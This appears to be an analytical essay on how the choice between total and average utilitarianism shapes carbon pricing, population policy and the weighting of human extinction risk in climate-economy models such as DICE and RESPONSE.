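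Under current climate policies, warming in 2200 is 4.17 °C with depopulation and 4.25 °C with stabilization, a difference of 0.08 °C. With much slower decarbonisation, the figures are 5.89 °C and 6.36 °C, a difference of 0.47 °C. The small effect of depopulation on warming therefore depends on emissions per person continuing to fall. It depends less on how strongly population affects emissions, since the difference remained small when Budolfson and colleagues made emissions exactly proportional to population in the model, a stronger link than in the 2017 study.

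They also added two economic effects that standard DICE omits. More people produce more ideas, which raise productivity, and children and retired people consume without working. Output per person is lower with stabilization for several decades, because the additional children have to grow up before they can work. In the long run, it is higher in all 192 versions of the model they tried.

These long-run gains cast doubt on the 2017 AU result, in which the smaller population ranked slightly higher in a model where population had no effect on innovation. They do not clearly reverse it, because Budolfson and colleagues did not add up the early losses and later gains, and a discounted period average gives the early losses more weight.

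If people eventually remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, a larger population could even end up with a cooler climate, because the carbon already in the air is a fixed quantity and a larger economy can afford to remove more of it. In one run where net removal begins in 2150, the larger population has the cooler climate after about 60 years. Kuruc (2026), another of the five authors, extends this argument in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* to renewable energy and climate-resilient infrastructure, whose high fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller economy.

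### Opposing results

Other economists have found larger climate benefits from slower population growth. In a 2020 LSE blog post, Peter Kruse-Andersen of the University of Copenhagen described a model in which a larger population does more research into clean technology, but new ideas become steadily harder to find. In the model, the extra consumption outweighs the extra research, so population growth harms the climate on balance even with strong climate policy. In *Fertility and climate change* (2023), Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti attributed three-quarters of the increase in emissions to population growth and concluded that the best policy combines carbon pricing with family planning.

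Budolfson and colleagues reply that these models let the population change too fast. Gerlagh and colleagues compare populations ranging from 8 to 12 billion in 2060, while the UN's 95% range for that year is 9.7 to 10.7 billion. A 2023 paper by Kruse-Andersen includes a scenario with just over 9 billion people of working age in 2100, far above the UN's range for that age group. This is a strong objection to the size of the estimated benefits but a weaker one to their direction, since Budolfson and colleagues also find slightly more warming with more people, at least until net removal begins.

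Some of the disagreement is about which effects to count. Gerlagh (2021) weighed the climate damage from an additional child against the child's contribution to knowledge, and in most cases found a net benefit to other families, with a median of €22,000 per child. Wexler's estimates from the 1990s had counted only the climate damage. Saraswati, Judge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Net benefit of smaller human populations to environmental integrity and individual health* for smaller populations, partly because of pollution, disease and the loss of other species. Budolfson and colleagues acknowledge that their main analysis leaves out environmental harms other than climate change.

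Pachauri, who is not an author of the 2025 paper, reviewed the wider debate and also concluded that slower population growth is not enough on its own as a climate strategy.

### The weighting effect remains

The 2025 results weaken the emissions effect as a reason for wanting a smaller population, but they do not weaken the weighting effect. In 2200, warming is almost the same on the two population paths, but 90% more people experience it on the larger one, so total utilitarianism gives that year's damage nearly twice as much weight.

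The forecast can therefore still have a large effect on the carbon price under TU, even if changing the population would hardly change the temperature. Budolfson and colleagues did not calculate that effect. They measured output per person, and they note that this measure does not count the additional lives in a larger population as a benefit in themselves.

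## 2017 to 2025: when policy changes how many people will live

In the 2017 study, climate policy could not change how many people live, but real policy might. Fleurbaey and colleagues mention gradual effects on births and deaths, as well as disasters that leave much of the planet uninhabitable. If extra warming would shrink the future population, each ton of carbon dioxide has a higher social cost under total utilitarianism (TU), because the missing lives count as a loss. Under average utilitarianism (AU), the cost rises only if average wellbeing also falls.

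Broome had raised this problem in *Climate Matters* (2012), in a passage that Arrhenius and colleagues quote. A small chance of catastrophe may account for much of the expected harm from climate change, and much of the harm of a catastrophe may come from the loss of population. But we do not know how to value a change in population, so we may be unable to value a large part of the harm from climate change. Broome added that climate change will continue while we work this out.

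### Extinction under each objective

Suppose 10 billion people live in each of ten periods, nobody lives in more than one, and everybody has a wellbeing of 10. If extinction came after the fifth period, 50 billion fewer people would live.

Under total utilitarianism, the score falls from 1 trillion to 500 billion, a loss of 10 for every missing life. The all-lives average stays at 10, so an average utilitarian who uses it sees no loss. Before discounting, the score under the 2017 study's period-average objective falls from 100 to 50, a loss of 10 for each missing period.

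The study's AU results therefore do not simply carry over to extinction. Its version of AU depends very little on how many people live in a period, but it does depend on whether anyone does. If a disaster prevented 99% of the lives in the later periods and left the remaining people's wellbeing at 10, the period-average score would not change. Preventing the last 1% as well would lower it by 10 per period. Under TU, the loss grows in proportion to the number of lives prevented.

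Extinction leaves the all-lives average unchanged only because wellbeing is constant. If the people in the last five periods would have had a wellbeing of 14, extinction lowers the average from 12 to 10. If they would have had a wellbeing of 6, extinction raises the average from 8 to 10, and an average utilitarian would have to call it an improvement.

### A climate model with extinction risk

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, built extinction into a climate-economy model called RESPONSE. Fleurbaey, who worked on the 2017 population study, was one of the four authors. They compared three policies: business as usual, which continues past emission trends, and two sets of emission cuts that limit warming to 3 °C or 2 °C. In the model, warming above 1 °C increases the chance that humanity dies out in any given year:

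yearly extinction risk = 0.1% + b × (warming in °C − 1)

The 0.1% comes from Stern's review, and b is the extra risk from each additional degree. If warming stays at 2 °C for a century, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving when b is 1 in 1,000, and a 33% chance when b is 1 in 100. Without any risk from warming, the chance is 90%.

Méjean and colleagues scored each possible future with a formula that runs from AU to TU:

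score = (number of people who ever live)^β × average wellbeing

They then averaged the scores over all possible extinction dates, weighted by probability. Setting β to 0 gives the all-lives average, and setting it to 1 gives total utilitarianism. If average wellbeing stays the same, doubling the number of lives doubles the score when β is 1, raises it by 41% when β is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged when β is 0. They used no pure time preference, but the chance of extinction reduces the weight of later generations.

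The table shows which policy scored highest with inequality aversion of 1.5. Méjean and colleagues tested β in steps of 0.1.

| Extra yearly extinction risk per °C (b) | β values that favour 3 °C | β values that favour 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | none |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 to 0.8 | 0.9 and 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 4 to 9 in 1 million | 0 (AU) | 0.1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 100 | none | all |

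A stronger preference for large populations never makes a weaker policy optimal here. But the optimal policy differs between average and total utilitarianism only when the extinction risk is small. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, a century at 2 °C adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, yet the strictest policy is already optimal under average utilitarianism.

Greater inequality aversion can widen the disagreement between TU and AU. When b is 1 in 1 million, TU favours the 2 °C policy at every level of inequality aversion tested, from 0.5 to 5. AU favours that policy only at levels of 1 or below. It favours the 3 °C policy from 1.5 to 2.5 and business as usual from 3 upwards.

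Low inequality aversion usually favours ambitious policy, as in other climate models where future people are richer, but not always. With β at 0.1 and the same extinction risk, the 2 °C policy is better than the 3 °C policy at low inequality aversion, worse in the middle of the range, and better again at an inequality aversion of 3 or more. Higher inequality aversion reduces the value of adding rich future people, but it also reduces the welfare lost by taking consumption from people above the model's minimum threshold. At high levels, this loss shrinks faster than the value of the added people.

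Ordinary climate damage affected the choice of policy much less than extinction risk did. Méjean and colleagues compared business as usual with the 3 °C policy under total utilitarianism with inequality aversion of 2, both with and without climate damage in the model. Including the damage changed the choice only when warming had no effect on extinction risk.

They also found that the model had to run for at least 10,000 years, because a shorter horizon can make business as usual look better by leaving out later generations. DICE runs for 300 years. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity has a 74% chance of surviving those 300 years, and roughly three-quarters of its expected future comes after them.

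The journal version, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (2020), reports the same general pattern. In *When opposites attract*, a 2019 draft of a follow-up, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues searched for the best of 250 carbon budgets, which are limits on total emissions after 2015. With inequality aversion of 3 and b at only 1 in 10 million, moving from AU to TU cut the best budget from 5,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide to less than 1,600 billion. The first budget allows more than 3 °C of warming, while the second keeps it close to 2 °C. The published follow-up, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), also links a preference for large populations to smaller budgets, but finds that this preference hardly matters at extreme levels of inequality aversion.

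These results show how AU and TU respond to an assumed risk, but they are weak evidence about the right climate target. Nobody has data to estimate b, and the 2019 draft acknowledges that human extinction from climate change may be highly unlikely. Both early models also treat catastrophe as all or nothing, so they do not cover warming that kills a large part of the population but leaves survivors.

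### How extinction risk changes the weight of the future

In the 2019 draft, an extremely high extinction risk reversed the usual result. When b was 1 in 10, the best policy allowed more emissions because future generations were so unlikely to exist that present consumption mattered more. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a similar problem arises with extinction risk in general.

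They use a parameter, θ, that runs from average utilitarianism at 0 to what they call aggregate utilitarianism, their name for TU, at 1. If M is the yearly risk of extinction and n is the yearly growth rate of the population, the weight on average wellbeing is multiplied each year by:

(1 − M) × (1 + n)^θ

Suppose the extinction risk is 1% a year. Average wellbeing a century from now then has 37% of today's weight under average utilitarianism (AU), whether the population grows, shrinks or stays constant. The weight under total utilitarianism (TU) is 60% if the population grows by 0.5% a year, 37% if it stays constant and 22% if it shrinks by 0.5% a year.

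This is the weighting effect from the 2017 study, with extinction risk in place of pure time preference. The AU end of the scale also uses the 2017 study's period average, whereas Méjean and colleagues use the all-lives average. The choice between AU and TU therefore does not affect discounting in Growiec and Prettner's model when the population is constant, but it can still change the best policy in RESPONSE.

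The paradox is that a greater danger of extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens their reason to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner apply this to climate change, pandemics and advanced AI. They allow an exception when people believe that a measure would lower the risk, but this exception covers much of what governments would want to fund. In their formula with a constant population, halving a yearly risk of 1% raises humanity's expected future from 100 years to 200. Halving a risk of 2% adds only 50 years, so part of the paradox remains. The paradox applies more clearly to investments that pay off later without making extinction less likely.

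### When rival views recommend the same policy

Broome's worry matters in practice only if the rival views lead to different decisions. Arrhenius and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2017 study, argue that these views may often lead to the same ones.

Their simplest example is a choice of how far to cut emissions, from 0% to 100%. Larger cuts score higher under both average utilitarianism (AU) and total utilitarianism (TU), so a 100% cut is best under both. A 90% cut is slightly worse under AU and much worse under TU, but policymakers can choose 100% without comparing the two scales or deciding which view is right.

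The example works only if the last and most expensive cuts are worth making under both views. That depends on costs and damages, and it is not always true in DICE. On the Ultralow population path, complete decarbonisation was never worth its cost under TU. Even when zero emissions is eventually optimal under both views, the optimal date can differ, and most of the disagreement in DICE is about timing. The agreement in Méjean and colleagues' results at higher extinction risks is closer to the example, although it partly reflects the short list of policies. The 2 °C policy was the strictest available, so the results do not show whether a stricter one would have been better under TU.

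Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge another limit. A politician who has to weigh climate policy against health care or taxes may need to know how much worse a 95% cut is than a 100% cut. Average and total utilitarianism give different answers.

Their more realistic example is a programme to improve girls' education and women's status in developing countries. They assume that:

- the women and the people around them have better lives
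- slower climate change and faster development raise average wellbeing in the long run
- some people who would have had good lives are never born, because women choose to have fewer children
- the lower risk from climate change adds more good lives in the future than the programme prevents this century.

If all of this is true, average wellbeing rises in every period, and so does the expected number of lives. Average wellbeing across everyone who ever lives also rises, because a larger share of them live in later, better times. Average utilitarianism, total utilitarianism and most other views would then support the programme.

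The last assumption is the doubtful one. Suppose the programme leads to 1 billion fewer births and that 100 billion equally good lives depend on humanity's survival. The expected number of lives would then rise only if the programme reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. In the 2025 comparison by Budolfson and colleagues, a much smaller population lowered warming in 2200 by only 0.08 °C. Even if b were 1 in 1,000, a difference of that size lasting a century would reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. The smaller population in that comparison also had far more than 1 billion fewer people.

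Education could reduce the risk in other ways, or raise wellbeing enough to make up for the missing lives. But Arrhenius and colleagues refer readers to the 2017 study for a detailed evaluation, and that study did not include extinction risk, and smaller populations scored much lower in it under TU. The example shows that agreement is possible, but not that real education programmes meet the conditions for it.

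Arrhenius and colleagues also offer a more theoretical response. The impossibility theorems in population ethics assume that there is no limit on population size, but no real policy will involve more people than there are atoms in the universe. A policymaker could therefore use total utilitarianism for all populations below some enormous limit and leave open how to judge larger ones. Arrhenius and colleagues prove that such a view can avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion and satisfy restricted versions of the other conditions.

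This helps people who already find total utilitarianism plausible for realistic cases, but it gives an average utilitarian no reason to accept it. A version of the Repugnant Conclusion can also arise for populations below the limit. If the limit is 10^58 lives and a very good life is worth 100 barely good ones, total utilitarianism still ranks a population of more than 10^57 barely good lives above one of 10^55 very good lives.

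### Why past lives can bring AU closer to TU

Broome had criticised the influence of past lives on the all-lives average. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) start from this influence in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* and find that, if enough other lives exist, an average utilitarian ranks outcomes almost like a total utilitarian with a critical level.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If m people with a wellbeing of w join N people who average a, the average changes by:

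m × (w − a) / (N + m)

If 100 billion people have lived with an average wellbeing of 5, adding 1 billion people at 6 raises the average by 0.0099, and adding 2 billion raises it by 0.0196, almost twice as much. In general, adding m people with wellbeing w to N people with average wellbeing a raises the average by m × (w − a) / (N + m). When N is very large, N + m is nearly the same under every policy, so the ranking of policies depends almost entirely on m × (w − a), which is the score under total utilitarianism (TU) with a critical level of a.

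Tarsney and Thomas call the lives that exist whatever we choose the background population. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, but the background population is far larger if animals' wellbeing counts. On deliberately low assumptions, they estimate that 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. If each mammal counts in proportion to its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, the total is still equivalent to about 23 trillion humans.

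They illustrate the effect with 10 billion present people and 100 quadrillion future people, each with a wellbeing of 2, who will exist only if humanity avoids catastrophe. With no background population, an average utilitarian considers the future people's existence about twice as valuable as raising present people's wellbeing from 1 to 1.5. With 10 trillion background lives at an average wellbeing of 0, the ratio rises to about 4,000. With 100 quintillion such lives, it is about 40 million, almost the same as under the critical-level view.

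An average utilitarian could avoid this by counting only lives that present choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it can lead two people with the same values and information to work against each other because they act at different times. These are good objections, but Broome would probably treat the influence of distant lives as another reason to reject averages altogether.

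The result also depends on how well the background population has lived, which is very hard to know. If that population's average wellbeing is close to zero, AU comes close to ordinary TU. If it is higher than the wellbeing of future people, AU implies that their existence would make the world worse. The result cannot be used to defend the study's period average, because the average for any future period leaves out people who lived in the past.

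### Ranking long-term risks

These differences matter most when a government must choose between preventing extinction and helping people who already exist. Suppose 8 billion people are alive now and, if humanity survives, 10 billion new people will live in each of ten later periods. Everyone has a wellbeing of 10. Programme A reduces the chance of extinction before the later periods by 0.2 percentage points, while programme B raises the wellbeing of everyone alive now by 0.1. The table gives the expected gains without discounting.

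| Objective | Programme A | Programme B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU | 2 billion | 0.8 billion | A |
| Sum of period averages | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| All-lives average, present and future people only | 0 | at least 0.007 | B |
| All-lives average with 10 trillion background lives at 0 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 | A |

The choice therefore depends on what an extra life is worth, but "average utilitarianism" alone does not determine the answer. The same is true of comparing a risk of extinction with a risk of lasting poverty, or a disaster that kills half of humanity with one that kills everyone.

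Other comparisons do not depend on the value of extra lives. If two programmes cost the same and differ only in how much they reduce the same extinction risk, everyone who thinks humanity's survival is good should choose the larger reduction. The value of extra lives also does not matter when comparing two risks that would lower wellbeing without changing who lives, although TU and the period average can still give different weights to people in crowded periods.

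Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that even preventing extinction and helping present people may often conflict less than they seem to. Economic growth, better technology and human development raise average wellbeing, and may also make wars and pandemics less likely. If these improvements reduce the risk of extinction about as well as specialised projects such as asteroid deflection, average and total utilitarianism would both favour them. This argument depends on growth and technology making humanity safer on balance. Growiec and Prettner list rapid progress in AI among the newer sources of extinction risk. If a technology makes people better off but extinction more likely, the value placed on extra lives matters again.
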